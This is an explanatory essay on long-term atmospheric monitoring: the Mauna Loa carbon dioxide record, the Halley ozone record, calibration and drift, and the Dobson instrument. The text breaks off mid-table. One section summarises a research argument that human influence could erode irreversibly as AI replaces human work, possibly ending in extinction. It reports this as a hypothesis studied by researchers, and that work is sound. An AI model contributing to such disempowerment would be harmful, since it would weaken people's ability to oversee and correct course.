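# Long-term atmospheric monitoring, the ozone hole, and the measurement of human influence under AI

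## Slow global changes that nobody can see

Atmospheric monitoring means measuring gases in the air repeatedly, at the same places and by comparable methods, over years or decades. Scientists do it because some changes in the atmosphere are too slow and widespread for anyone to notice without instruments. The two best-known examples are the rise of carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone over Antarctica.

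Charles David Keeling, a scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa in 1958. His first reading, on 29 March of that year, was 313 parts per million. By May 2026 the level there was 432 parts per million, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). The first figure is a single reading from March and the second is for May, when the level peaks each year, but a fairer comparison would change the rise of 119 parts per million by only a few parts per million.

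The ozone record comes from Halley, a British research station in Antarctica where observers have measured the ozone overhead since 1956. For the first two decades, the normal October value was about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick, according to the British Antarctic Survey, which runs the station. Signs of a decline go back to 1976. By 1984, the ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* gives a decline of 40 percent in less than a decade, but for Antarctica as a whole. The first widely read report of the decline was *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, published by Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin in May 1985.

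Both discoveries needed a baseline record, a series of comparable measurements that starts early enough and runs long enough to show a later change. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three scientists who reported the ozone loss, told UKRI that someone who takes only occasional readings cannot tell a one-off event from a systematic change. His group had continuous data from 1956, and he thinks this put it ahead of everyone else.

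### What makes a concern diffuse

A concern is diffuse to the extent that it has many small causes, affects nearly everyone, takes effect long after those causes, and is hard for any single observer to notice. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone depletion both fit this description, though not equally well.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and halons, related gases that contain bromine, in fire-suppression systems for computer rooms and aircraft engines. People who bought refrigerators had little reason to think about the upper atmosphere, and no single leak had a measurable effect on it. Carbon dioxide has even more contributors, since everyone who burns fuel emits some.

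The harm is also hard for any one person to see. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, cites a United Nations estimate that the world would have had 14 percent more skin cancer cases by 2030 without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls CFCs. But a doctor would have seen a somewhat busier clinic, and could not have told which patients' cancers were caused by ozone loss.

CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 years or more, so UKRI does not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until after 2070, even if all emissions stop. If people wait for obvious harm before they act, that harm will continue for several decades after they do.

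A person who spent one spring at Halley would have seen one October value and had nothing to compare it with. Experts elsewhere were not much better placed. Farman and colleagues criticised the habit of taking models of a single latitude, 30° north, as estimates for the whole globe. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), the NASA satellite ozone scientists Bhartia and McPeters recall that before 1985 scientists expected total ozone to fall by about 1 percent per decade, averaged over the globe. They say that nobody expected to detect such a loss for a decade or longer, because ozone varies a lot naturally and instruments could not hold their calibration well enough.

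Natural variation can still mislead anyone who looks at one year at a time. The 2025 ozone hole, the area of severe thinning that forms over Antarctica each spring, was among the smallest in recent decades. On its worst day it was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010, according to the United Nations weather agency (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres between early September and the end of October. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, attributes this mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates very cold air over Antarctica in winter and spring, and still considers the recovery on track. Levels of ozone-depleting gases that last for half a century cannot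 have changed much in twelve months, so weather must explain most of the difference between the two years.

The ozone hole, however, was less diffuse than the problem scientists had expected. October ozone over Halley fell by around 3 percent a year for two decades from 1976, roughly thirty times the global rate that models predicted. The loss was also in one place, and satellites could produce a picture of it. Shanklin believes that politicians acted so fast because of this picture and the link to cancer. Carbon dioxide has no comparable hole, and it seems unwise to assume that the next slow change will have one.

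### The ozone layer, carbon dioxide and their units

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 percent of it forms the ozone layer in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, *Expanding the Watch*, 2026).

CFCs reach the stratosphere because they are unreactive. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out, so they last long enough for winds to carry them up. The much stronger ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits the molecules and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a large amount of ozone.

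The process goes much further over Antarctica. In winter the polar vortex traps a mass of air, the temperature in the ozone layer drops below −78°C, and clouds form. Reactions on the cloud surfaces convert chlorine into an active form, which breaks down ozone quickly when the sun returns in spring. This is why the Halley readings fell most in September and October, and why a station on another continent would have been poorly placed to detect the loss.

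Carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas, which traps heat in the lower atmosphere, and no chemical reaction there destroys it. Plants and the oceans absorb some, but much of what people add by burning fuel stays in the air for decades or far longer. Winds mix the air within a hemisphere in weeks to months and between hemispheres in about a year. Because this mixing is much faster than the removal, carbon dioxide from a power station in Ohio eventually raises the level in Tasmania by nearly as much as in Ohio. Although carbon dioxide is heavier than air, it does not settle near the ground, because turbulence keeps the air mixed.

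Because carbon dioxide mixes well through the atmosphere, readings from one well-chosen mountain can represent a very large area. UC San Diego describes the Mauna Loa readings as representing the average state of the atmosphere in the northern hemisphere. Keeling could see the seasonal effect of the hemisphere's plants in them. The level peaks in May, falls while plants grow, and rises again in the autumn as they die back. Because of the same mixing, the level at Mauna Loa reflects the total amount of the gas but gives little clue to who released it.

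Scientists usually measure carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), the number of molecules of the gas in every million molecules of dry air. They specify dry air because the amount of water vapour changes from day to day and would otherwise shift the figure. At 432 ppm, carbon dioxide makes up a little over 0.04 percent of the air. Scientists measure much rarer gases, such as CFCs, in parts per trillion (ppt).

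Ozone's share of the air changes with height, so ozone over a station needs another kind of unit. G. M. B. Dobson, the British physicist who designed the standard ozone instrument, instead considered all the ozone in a vertical column above one place, now called total column ozone. If that ozone were brought down to the ground, at 0°C and normal surface pressure, each hundredth of a millimetre of its thickness would be one Dobson unit (DU). The Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* compares a typical column, about 300 DU or 3 millimetres, to two stacked pennies. The October 1996 value over Halley was 149 DU, about the thickness of one penny.

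The two records differ in their measurand, the exact quantity an instrument is meant to measure. Instruments at Mauna Loa measure the proportion of a gas in the air at one spot, while those at Halley measure the total amount of a gas overhead, at all heights combined.

### Precision, accuracy and stability

Precision is how closely repeated readings of the same thing agree. Accuracy is how close they are to the true value. Stability is whether the instrument's error stays the same over the years. People often confuse the three, which is harmless for most everyday measurements but not for slow trends.

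Suppose the ozone column over some station is 300 DU and falls by 1 percent in ten years, about the decline scientists expected before 1985. Instrument A's readings are always 5 percent too low. Instrument B is exactly right on the first day, but its optics slowly change, and after ten years its readings are 1 percent too high.

| | First year (DU) | Ten years later (DU) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
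| True ozone column | 300.0 | 297.0 | −1.0% |
| Instrument A (always 5% low) | 285.0 | 282.2 | −1.0% |
| Instrument B (correct at first, then drifting) | 300.0 | 300.0 | 0.0% |

Instrument B is closer to the truth than instrument A on every day of those ten years. Yet instrument A's readings show the loss correctly, because a constant percentage error cancels out when one compares two dates, while instrument B's readings show no loss at all. The fault in instrument B is drift, a slow change in the instrument that looks like a change in the air or, in this case, hides one.

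Poor precision is easier to deal with than drift, because averaging more readings reduces the scatter. If single readings scatter by about 9 DU, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only about 0.9 DU, which is small enough to detect a fall of 3 DU, though not by a wide margin. More readings do not help instrument B, because its drift affects all of them alike.

The British Antarctic Survey concludes that the photographic ozone readings taken in 1958 at the French station Dumont d'Urville amount to random scatter. The photographic instrument had errors of 20 to 50 percent, and its readings did not match those from a Dobson instrument at the time. Some people have nevertheless cited them as evidence that severe ozone loss came before CFCs could have caused it.

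Scripps and NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, keep independent records of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa. For May 2026 Scripps reported 432.0 ppm and NOAA 432.3 ppm, but both found a rise of 1.8 ppm since May 2025. As long as the gap between them stays about the same, it hardly matters to the trend which record is right. Their agreement on the rise is also better evidence than either record alone, a point that the climate scientists' blog RealClimate makes about the ozone loss too.

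Instrument drift damaged the early satellite record of ozone. NASA launched two ultraviolet instruments on its Nimbus-7 satellite in October 1978, and within a year contaminants on their optical surfaces had degraded both. According to Bhartia and McPeters, an international panel then judged the instruments unsuitable for monitoring the small changes that models predicted. NASA staff did not find a way to improve the total ozone record until around 1983.

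Accuracy still matters, because instruments wear out and have to be replaced. If the station staff in the example swapped instrument A for a perfect one halfway through, the record would jump by about 5 percent, several times the change they were looking for. To prevent such jumps, staff tie every reading to a calibration scale, a set of reference standards that gives old and new instruments the same zero point and unit size.

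The Halley record itself has needed correction. *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) came out of a review that found inconsistent constants in use for the different instruments at two British stations. The reviewers then recalculated the data. Scientists later adopted new laboratory values for how strongly ozone absorbs ultraviolet light. The archive's custodians use these values for all readings from 1973 onwards and have approximately corrected the earlier ones to match, according to the notes to *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* (Shanklin, 2020). Without that correction, the record would contain an artificial step just a few years before the real decline began. Using one make of instrument removes one source of error, but the constants must also agree, so the British Antarctic Survey is a little too confident when it writes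 that this makes it "certain" that measured changes are changes in the atmosphere.

Dulguerov and colleagues, who work at WMO, say ozone monitoring needs accuracy of around 1 to 3 percent and stability over decades. Stability is the harder requirement. A global loss of 1 percent a decade would be no larger than the permitted error in a single reading, so only instruments whose errors stay constant could detect it.

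### A possible slow change in human influence

Some AI researchers think another slow and diffuse change may be coming. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that human influence could shrink step by step as AI replaces people in the work that institutions depend on. Human influence here means the degree to which what people want and decide shapes economies, cultures and governments. People steer these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have less reason to care what its citizens want. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, if companies and governments just followed their ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could become irreversible and might even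 end in human extinction. They support this hypothesis with argument and historical comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue, but do not present a measured trend.

A gradual loss of human influence to AI would be fairly similar to the atmospheric cases. It would come from millions of separate decisions to use AI for some task, most of them sensible on their own terms. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy might look healthy by the usual measures throughout. Two differences make the problem harder. They concede that many of the systems in question lack an external reference point, whereas a chemist can check an instrument against a gas of known composition. Also, ozone depletion did not weaken the governments that had to respond to it, while a loss of human influence would, by definition, weaken people's ability to correct course once they noticed. Kulveit and colleagues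 propose some indicators, such as AI's share of economic output, but these would still have to be measured to produce a baseline record.

What made the atmospheric records good enough to reveal changes that nobody could see and to establish their causes? What would a record of comparable length and quality look like for human influence?

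## Measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

### Scattered readings before 1957

In the first half of the twentieth century, some scientists suspected that burning coal and oil was adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but they could not show it. They had relatively few measurements, and these varied widely, according to the Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve*. Part of the problem was that chemists relied on reactions in solution, which the program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* describes as considerably less accurate than the method Keeling later used. Location probably mattered too, because the carbon dioxide level beside a forest or a town can change by many parts per million (ppm) within a few hours, so two chemists could disagree even if both had measured correctly. A rise of about 1 ppm a year would have taken decades to stand out from that scatter.

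In 1953 Keeling took a postdoctoral position at the California Institute of Technology, where he joined a project on the balance of carbonate between surface water, limestone and the air. The project required him to measure carbon dioxide in air, so he built a precise instrument and took it to Big Sur, on the Californian coast, where he sampled day and night. The air held more carbon dioxide at night, but every afternoon the level returned to about 310 ppm. He found the same afternoon level in the rain forests of the Olympic Peninsula and in mountain forests in Arizona.

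Keeling found the explanation in a book on meteorology. In the afternoon, turbulence mixes the air near the ground with a deep layer above it, so a sample represents the air over a large part of the hemisphere. At night, the air near the ground is still and traps the carbon dioxide that plants and soil release. Much of the variation that had puzzled earlier chemists was therefore local. The background concentration was steady, so a sufficiently accurate instrument might detect a small change in it.

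### The manometer, the analyser and the reference gases

Keeling used a manometer, which gave absolute values but was slow, and an infrared analyser, which ran continuously but could only compare one gas sample with another.

A manometer measures pressure, and Keeling used his to count molecules. The operator fills a vessel with air, records its pressure and temperature, and then draws the air through a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen. Carbon dioxide freezes in the trap while nitrogen and oxygen pass through. The operator then lets the frozen gas warm up in a much smaller vessel and measures its pressure there. At a known volume and temperature, the pressure of a gas gives the number of molecules, so the carbon dioxide's share of the air is approximately

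share = (p / P) × (v / V) × (T / t)

where P, V and T are the pressure, volume and temperature of the air in the large vessel, and p, v and t are those of the carbon dioxide in the small one.

The small vessel makes the measurement practical by raising the pressure of the carbon dioxide. NOAA's present manometer works on the same principle, with vessels of about 6 litres and 7 millilitres (Hall, Crotwell and colleagues, 2021, *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration scale*). If the large vessel holds air at 100 kilopascals, roughly normal surface pressure, with 400 ppm of carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide contributes only 0.04 kilopascals. In a vessel about 860 times smaller it exerts 34 kilopascals, which a good gauge can read very accurately. Nitrous oxide freezes along with the carbon dioxide, so the operators measure it separately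 and subtract it.

The manometric method depends only on pressure, temperature and volume, which laboratories can check against national standards. NOAA's staff take two or three months to measure each of their main standards three times, so the manometer is too slow for hourly measurements of outside air.

Keeling turned to infrared analysers to measure carbon dioxide. The gas absorbs infrared light at certain wavelengths, so an analyser can measure how much of it is in a stream of air by how much of that light the air absorbs. Keeling bought four analysers with US Weather Bureau money for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. He placed one each at Mauna Loa, Little America in Antarctica and La Jolla in California, and kept the fourth in the laboratory to analyse air that colleagues had collected in glass flasks.

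The analyser recorded its output as a pen line on a moving chart, not in parts per million, and the height of the line depended on the pressure in the instrument and its condition as well as on the gas. The operators therefore fed the analyser a reference gas with a known carbon dioxide content from a steel cylinder for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of outside air, and read only the difference between the two lines. Drift in the analyser affects the air and the reference gas almost equally within half an hour, so it largely cancels out.

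This moved the risk of drift from the analyser to the cylinders. Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues (1976) describe their checks for drift in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*. They compared each working cylinder 20 or 30 times with longer-lasting standards at the observatory, and 30 times with similar standards at Scripps, partly before and partly after its use in Hawaii. They compared the observatory's standards with those at Scripps at least 100 times, and certain Scripps standards at least 150 times with a special set of gases that they had measured by manometer. Single comparisons of outside air with a reference gas scattered by about 0.3 ppm, but the daily averages were uncertain by less than 0.1 ppm relative to the manometer standards.

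When Keeling and his colleagues carried out an exhaustive set of manometer measurements in 1974, they found that the Scripps standards had drifted by 0.06 ppm a year. They also found that the analyser responded differently to carbon dioxide in pure nitrogen, which they had used for their reference gases, than to the same amount in air. The difference was equivalent to almost 4 ppm.

They could correct both errors because they had kept the calibration history. The corrections raised the measured increase in the annual average at Mauna Loa between 1959 and 1971 from 9.7 ppm to 10.7 ppm, so the errors had hidden almost a tenth of the increase. The corrected scale was also about 3 ppm higher throughout, so Keeling's first reading of 313 ppm would be about 316 ppm on it.

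### The site and the choice of hours

Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested continuous measurements at the bureau's new station on Mauna Loa. Roger Revelle, who hired Keeling at Scripps, preferred large surveys of the atmosphere and ocean about once a decade. Wexler's plan was better for detecting a slow change, for the same reason Shanklin gave about occasional ozone readings.

The observatory stands 3,400 metres up the volcano's northern slope, surrounded by miles of lava with no plants or soil. Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, reports that readings at La Jolla, a less favourable site, were highly variable and were highest in light winds from the direction of Los Angeles. He could use only the lowest readings, assuming they came from nearly clean air.

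Mauna Loa has its own contamination, however. A line of volcanic vents about 4 kilometres upslope from the observatory releases carbon dioxide. Air usually flows down the mountain at night and sometimes brings irregular bursts of the gas. The wind reverses in the morning, and the level often peaks around midday, probably because the rising air carries carbon dioxide that vegetation and soil released overnight. The level then falls until early evening, as air arrives that has passed over forests absorbing the gas. This fall averages about 1 ppm and can reach 5 ppm in summer, several times the annual rise that Keeling was trying to measure.

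People also disturbed the readings. The station ran on a diesel generator until 1967, and a paved road brought cars to it from July 1969. Keeling and colleagues found that midday peaks of more than 1.5 ppm became much more common around the time the road was finished, and much rarer after March 1971, when a locked chain gate closed the road half a kilometre from the air intakes. An open house in January 1971 caused a visible series of peaks in the hourly readings.

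To avoid local contamination, Keeling used only measurements from periods with downslope or strong sideways winds in which the carbon dioxide level stayed nearly constant for several hours or more. Air that has travelled for days over the ocean is well mixed, so its carbon dioxide level changes very gradually, whereas a nearby source causes quick fluctuations.

NOAA now applies a similar idea with fixed numerical rules, described in *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008). A computer program marks each hour that is unsuitable for the background average with a letter, called a flag. The table lists the rules and the share of hours each one removed in 2014.

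| Flag | Reason | Share of hours in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Background air | 37.9% |
| V | The five-minute averages within the hour vary too much (standard deviation above 0.30 ppm) | 6.6% |
| U | The hour falls between 11 am and 7 pm, when air from the vegetation below is likely | 30.6% |
| D | The hourly average differs from the previous one by more than 0.25 ppm | 12.1% |
| S or N | One or two acceptable hours stand isolated among flagged ones | 3.0% |
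| * or I | There is no valid air measurement, for example during calibration | 9.8% |

Most flagged hourly readings are accurate, but they measure air that doesn't represent the background atmosphere. NOAA keeps them in the public files so that users can apply different selection rules. Tans and Thoning say the flags are sometimes inappropriate and advise users to adjust the selection where necessary.

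Keeling and colleagues tested whether setting aside six hours in ten could by itself produce a trend. They recalculated the annual averages using all the data except the roughly 4 percent with obvious local contamination. Between 1965 and 1971 the average rose by 6.03 ppm in the selected data and 6.02 ppm in the fuller data. Selection had almost no effect on the rise because the midday peaks and afternoon dips nearly cancelled out, but it did make the curve smoother, which helps in studying individual months.

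### The seasonal cycle and the yearly rise

The seasonal cycle at Mauna Loa surprised Keeling. The carbon dioxide level rose by 1 ppm between March and April 1958, was lowest in October, and followed the same course in 1959. By 1960 he had enough data from other places to see how the cycle varied across the globe. The seasonal swing was larger farther north, where the lowest month also came earlier, and he found no seasonal trend in the southern hemisphere.

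This pattern suggested that land plants were the cause, since the north has far more of them outside the tropics. Keeling also had evidence from carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon that makes up about 1 percent of the total. Plants take up ordinary carbon-12 a little more readily, so they contain proportionally less carbon-13. He calculated that the carbon dioxide entering and leaving the air with the seasons had about 2.2 percent less carbon-13 than the reference standard, close to the values for forest air and land plants. He called his conclusion tentative because he had few isotope measurements, but it has held up well.

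The yearly rise was harder to see, because it was several times smaller than the seasonal swing. Keeling compared yearly averages, and wherever his data covered more than one year, the second year's average was higher than the first's. At the South Pole, where he had the longest record, the level was rising by about 1.3 ppm a year. His estimate for the northern Pacific was between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year.

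The South Pole figure nearly matched the 1.4 ppm a year that Keeling expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. He warned against concluding that the oceans absorbed none of it, because a small change in whatever drove the seasonal cycle could have offset their absorption for a year or two. With fourteen years of data, Keeling and colleagues reported that only about half of the fossil carbon dioxide was staying in the air.

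From 1959 to 1971 carbon dioxide rose by 3.4 percent at Mauna Loa and 3.1 percent at the South Pole. The similarity is the best early evidence that local conditions did not cause the rise Keeling measured in Hawaii. Volcanic vents, cars and tropical forest could have distorted the Mauna Loa readings, but they could not have produced nearly the same increase at the South Pole.

The rise has since accelerated. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* (Betts, Jones and colleagues, UK Met Office) gives an average rise of 0.86 ppm a year for the 1960s, 2.41 ppm for the 2010s and 2.61 ppm for 2020–2025. The monthly average was 429.12 ppm in July 2026, up from 427.87 ppm a year earlier, according to NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives a projected global average of 427.7 ppm for the year.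 Mauna Loa is usually a good guide to the global rise, but the local and global levels are not identical.

### How much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air

Comparing the rise with emissions requires converting parts per million (ppm) into tonnes. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of dry air, where a mole is a fixed number of molecules. One part per million of that is 1.77 × 10¹⁴ moles. A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams, so 1 ppm corresponds to about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

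Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has recently risen by 2.61 ppm a year, or about 20.4 billion tonnes. People emitted 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, counting fossil fuels, cement and changes in land use such as deforestation. About 48 percent of those emissions stay in the air, and plants, soils and oceans absorb the remaining 22.4 billion tonnes.

The Scripps CO2 Program gives a higher share, 57 percent, mainly because it divides by fossil-fuel emissions only. Dividing the recent rise by fossil emissions of about 38 billion tonnes gives 53 percent. Either figure is reasonable, but comparing them requires adjusting for which emissions each counts.

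The share of emissions that stays in the air also changes a lot from year to year. Total emissions have grown by only about 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, so 42.8 billion tonnes is a rough figure for other recent years too. Using that figure, the rise of 2.11 ppm in 2022 corresponds to 38 percent of emissions, and the record rise of 3.58 ppm in 2024 to 65 percent. Betts and colleagues attribute much of this variation to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that brings heat and drought to tropical land, where plants then absorb less carbon dioxide. The rise at Mauna Loa in a single year is therefore weak evidence about that year's emissions.

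The air gains less carbon dioxide than people emit, so land and ocean together must be absorbing more than they release and cannot be the net source of the rise. The emission totals are estimates that researchers revise. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest figures for past fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than the previous ones, largely because cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than researchers had thought. Emissions from land use are even harder to estimate. But nature could be the net source only if true emissions were less than half the estimated totals, and no plausible revision comes near that.

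### A second record and a revised scale

In the early 1960s the rise in carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa appeared to slow down, and after 1967 it sped up again. Keeling and colleagues suspected that the slowdown might be partly an instrumental error, since a funding cut had interrupted the measurements in 1964. They could not check this, because nobody else had a continuous northern hemisphere record to compare with theirs.

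NOAA began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in May 1974, alongside the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The two groups use different analysers and different rules for selecting background air, and each maintains its own calibration scale. From 1974 to 2019 their monthly averages differed by 0.07 ppm on average, as Tans and Thoning report. NOAA also checks its analyser against air samples that staff collect weekly with a battery-powered pump on the lava, away from the buildings. The sample results differ from the analyser's readings by 0.12 ppm on average.

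The gap of 0.3 ppm in May 2026 was larger than usual, but it is only about a ninth of one year's rise. NOAA treats its most recent year of data as preliminary until it has recalibrated the reference gases, so the 0.3 ppm figure may still change.

The agreement between the Scripps and NOAA records has limits as evidence. Scripps was the World Meteorological Organization's central laboratory for carbon dioxide standards until NOAA took over in 1995. From about 1980 until then, NOAA used laboratory standards whose values Scripps had assigned, and its later records partly reflect that history. An error in the Scripps standards could therefore have affected both records in the same way. Both groups also sample air on the same mountain, so their agreement tests the instruments and data processing but not the site. Records from the South Pole and other distant stations provide that test.

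NOAA's current analyser, in use since 2019, measures how quickly laser light fades between mirrors. The light fades faster when there is more carbon dioxide to absorb it. The analyser still needs reference gases, so staff compare it with one every hour and with five standards about every two weeks. They also measure two "target" gases as if their contents were unknown. If the result differs from the known value, there is a problem with the calibration.

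All these cylinders ultimately depend on a small set of primary standards, which NOAA measures by manometer. In 2021 Hall and colleagues reported that the standards' assigned values were slightly too low. The software had used a gas constant for a temperature 10 degrees too high, and the rubber-like seals of the small vessel had been absorbing a little carbon dioxide. Correcting both errors raised the scale by 0.18 ppm at 400 ppm. Standards the same laboratory prepared separately, by weighing carbon dioxide and mixing it with clean air, agreed with the new scale to within 0.03 ppm on average.

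If NOAA had applied the 0.18 ppm increase only to new readings, the record would have shown an artificial jump equal to about 7 percent of a year's rise. Worse, a station that had changed scales would have appeared to have more carbon dioxide than one that had not. NOAA therefore reassigned values to the primary standards, then to the secondary standards it had compared with them, and then to the working cylinders. It used the corrected cylinder values to recalculate air measurements back to about 1980 from the original instrument readings. Its older data remain on the Scripps scale in use at the time, because the uncertainties of the early methods are much larger than the likely error in the scale.

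Laboratories that cannot go back to the raw data can use a conversion formula from Hall and colleagues:

new value = 1.00079 × old value − 0.142 ppm

The formula adds 0.11 ppm to an old reading of 320 ppm and 0.19 ppm to one of 420 ppm, so it changes a 100 ppm rise by less than 0.1 ppm. Recalculating from the raw readings is still better because it removes mistakes that the formula cannot. For example, NOAA found that it had entered one primary standard in a table as 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64 ppm, and that it had not corrected for another cylinder's drift during 2008 and 2009.

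### What the curve cannot show

The Mauna Loa curve shows how much carbon dioxide has been in the air since 1958 and how fast the amount is changing. Researchers extended the record further back by measuring air trapped in polar ice. That air contained about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide in the warm periods between ice ages and about 200 ppm during the ice ages.

The Mauna Loa curve cannot show where the added carbon came from, since one carbon dioxide molecule absorbs infrared light much like another. Comparing the rise with emissions rules out nature as the net source, but emissions estimates depend on economic statistics. Isotopes provide a check that doesn't rely on those statistics. Coal, oil and gas formed from ancient organisms, so they are poor in carbon-13, and the proportion of carbon-13 in the air has fallen as people have burned them. Carbon dioxide from volcanoes or the ocean would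 not have lowered it nearly as much.

Dying forests would also lower the share of carbon-13, but carbon-14 measurements can distinguish their carbon from that of fossil fuels. Carbon-14 is radioactive and decays over thousands of years, so wood from a living forest contains it and coal contains none. In the 1950s the chemist Hans Suess found that, after allowing for decay, recent wood held less carbon-14 than older wood, as expected if fossil carbon was diluting the carbon-14 in the air. Nuclear weapons tests then added a large amount of carbon-14 to the atmosphere, which made later readings harder to interpret.

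Oxygen measurements provide another test of where the added carbon dioxide comes from, because burning fuel uses up oxygen and a volcanic release of carbon dioxide does not. The loss is hard to measure because oxygen makes up about 209,000 ppm of dry air and falls by only a few parts per million a year. Ralph Keeling, Charles David Keeling's son and now the director of the Scripps programme, developed a method in the 1980s that could detect it, and the measured level has fallen ever since. His measurements also help to show what happens to the half of emissions that does not stay in the air. Plants release oxygen when they absorb carbon dioxide, but seawater does not, so the gap between the expected and measured fall in oxygen indicates how much carbon dioxide the land absorbed.

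The analyser on Mauna Loa measures the concentration of carbon dioxide, not its effect on temperature. Scientists established the warming from thermometer records on land and at sea, and linked it to carbon dioxide partly with satellite instruments that measure the infrared radiation leaving the Earth. Over the decades, less radiation has escaped at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs.

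## The Dobson spectrophotometer and its network

Keeling could pump outside air through his analyser, but most ozone is at least 10 kilometres up, so an observer on the ground has to measure it from a distance. In the 1920s Dobson did this with sunlight. Ozone removes some of the sun's ultraviolet light on its way down, and his instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, shows how much is missing.

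### Comparing two wavelengths

Ozone absorbs light strongly at a wavelength of 305.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and only weakly at 325 nanometres. The more ozone sunlight passes through, the dimmer the shorter wavelength becomes relative to the longer one. Above the atmosphere, the ratio of the sun's brightness at the two wavelengths is practically constant. An observer who knows that ratio and measures the ratio at the ground can calculate the amount of ozone in between.

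The ratio of brightness at two wavelengths is a more reliable measurement than the brightness at one, because a dirty window dims both wavelengths by nearly the same proportion and hardly changes the ratio.

*Operations Handbook* (Komhyr and Evans, 2008), the manual that station staff use, describes the path of light through the instrument. Light enters through a window in the top, and a prism reflects it onto a narrow slit. A quartz lens makes the beam parallel, a second prism spreads it into its wavelengths, and a mirror sends it back through that prism and the lens to form a sharp spectrum. Two slits in the plane of the spectrum let through only the wanted wavelengths.

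The longer wavelength is brighter. Before its light reaches the slit, it passes through an optical wedge, a pair of quartz plates with a metal coating that ranges from almost clear to almost opaque. The observer turns a dial to slide the wedge across the beam until the two wavelengths are equally bright.

To find that point, the instrument uses a motor-driven wheel to let the two beams through alternately. They pass through a second set of prisms and lenses, which removes scattered light, and land on the same part of a photomultiplier, a tube that converts light into electric current. The current pulsates and moves the needle of a meter unless the beams are equally bright, in which case the current is steady and the needle stays at zero. The observer then converts the dial's position to the ratio using the instrument's calibration table.

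Like Keeling's reference gas, this method corrects for drift in the detector. If the photomultiplier loses a tenth of its sensitivity, both beams produce a tenth less current and the balance point stays where it was. The wedge and the optics, however, must not change. Temperature also matters, because quartz bends light slightly differently when it is warmer, so observers read a thermometer and adjust the wavelength setting.

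### From the light ratio to the ozone column

Each thin layer of ozone absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the logarithm of the brightness falls in a straight line as the amount of ozone grows. If I and I′ are the brightness of the short and long wavelengths at the ground, and I₀ and I₀′ their brightness above the atmosphere, observers work with

N = log(I₀/I₀′) − log(I/I′)

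in base-10 logarithms. When N is 1, the shorter wavelength has become ten times weaker relative to the longer one. Ozone, air and haze all contribute to it:

N = (α − α′) μ X + (β − β′) m (p/p₀) + (δ − δ′) sec Z

X is the ozone column in atmosphere-centimetres, the thickness in centimetres it would have as a layer of pure gas, so 300 DU is 0.300. The slant path μ is the length of the sunlight's path through the ozone layer divided by that of a vertical path, and is about 2 when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. The coefficients α and α′ express how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength. The term with β accounts for scattering by air molecules and depends on m, the equivalent of μ for the whole atmosphere, and on the station's air pressure p relative to the sea-level value p₀. The term with δ accounts for haze, and Z is the sun's angle from the vertical.

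Everything in the equation is known except X and the haze, which Komhyr and Evans say nobody can estimate satisfactorily. Observers therefore measure two pairs of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other. They usually combine the pair described above, which they call A, with a pair at 317.5 and 339.9 nanometres, called D. Haze affects the two pairs almost equally, but ozone affects the A pair nearly five times as much. The subtraction removes most of the haze and keeps most of the ozone signal:

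X = (N_A − N_D) / (1.432 μ) − 0.007 (m/μ) (p/p₀)

The table lists the coefficients the International Ozone Commission adopted from 1992, and the value of N each pair would give for 300 DU at sea level, with a slant path of 2 and no haze. The C pair is useful when the sun is low.

| Pair | Wavelengths (nm) | Ozone coefficient | Air coefficient | N for 300 DU |
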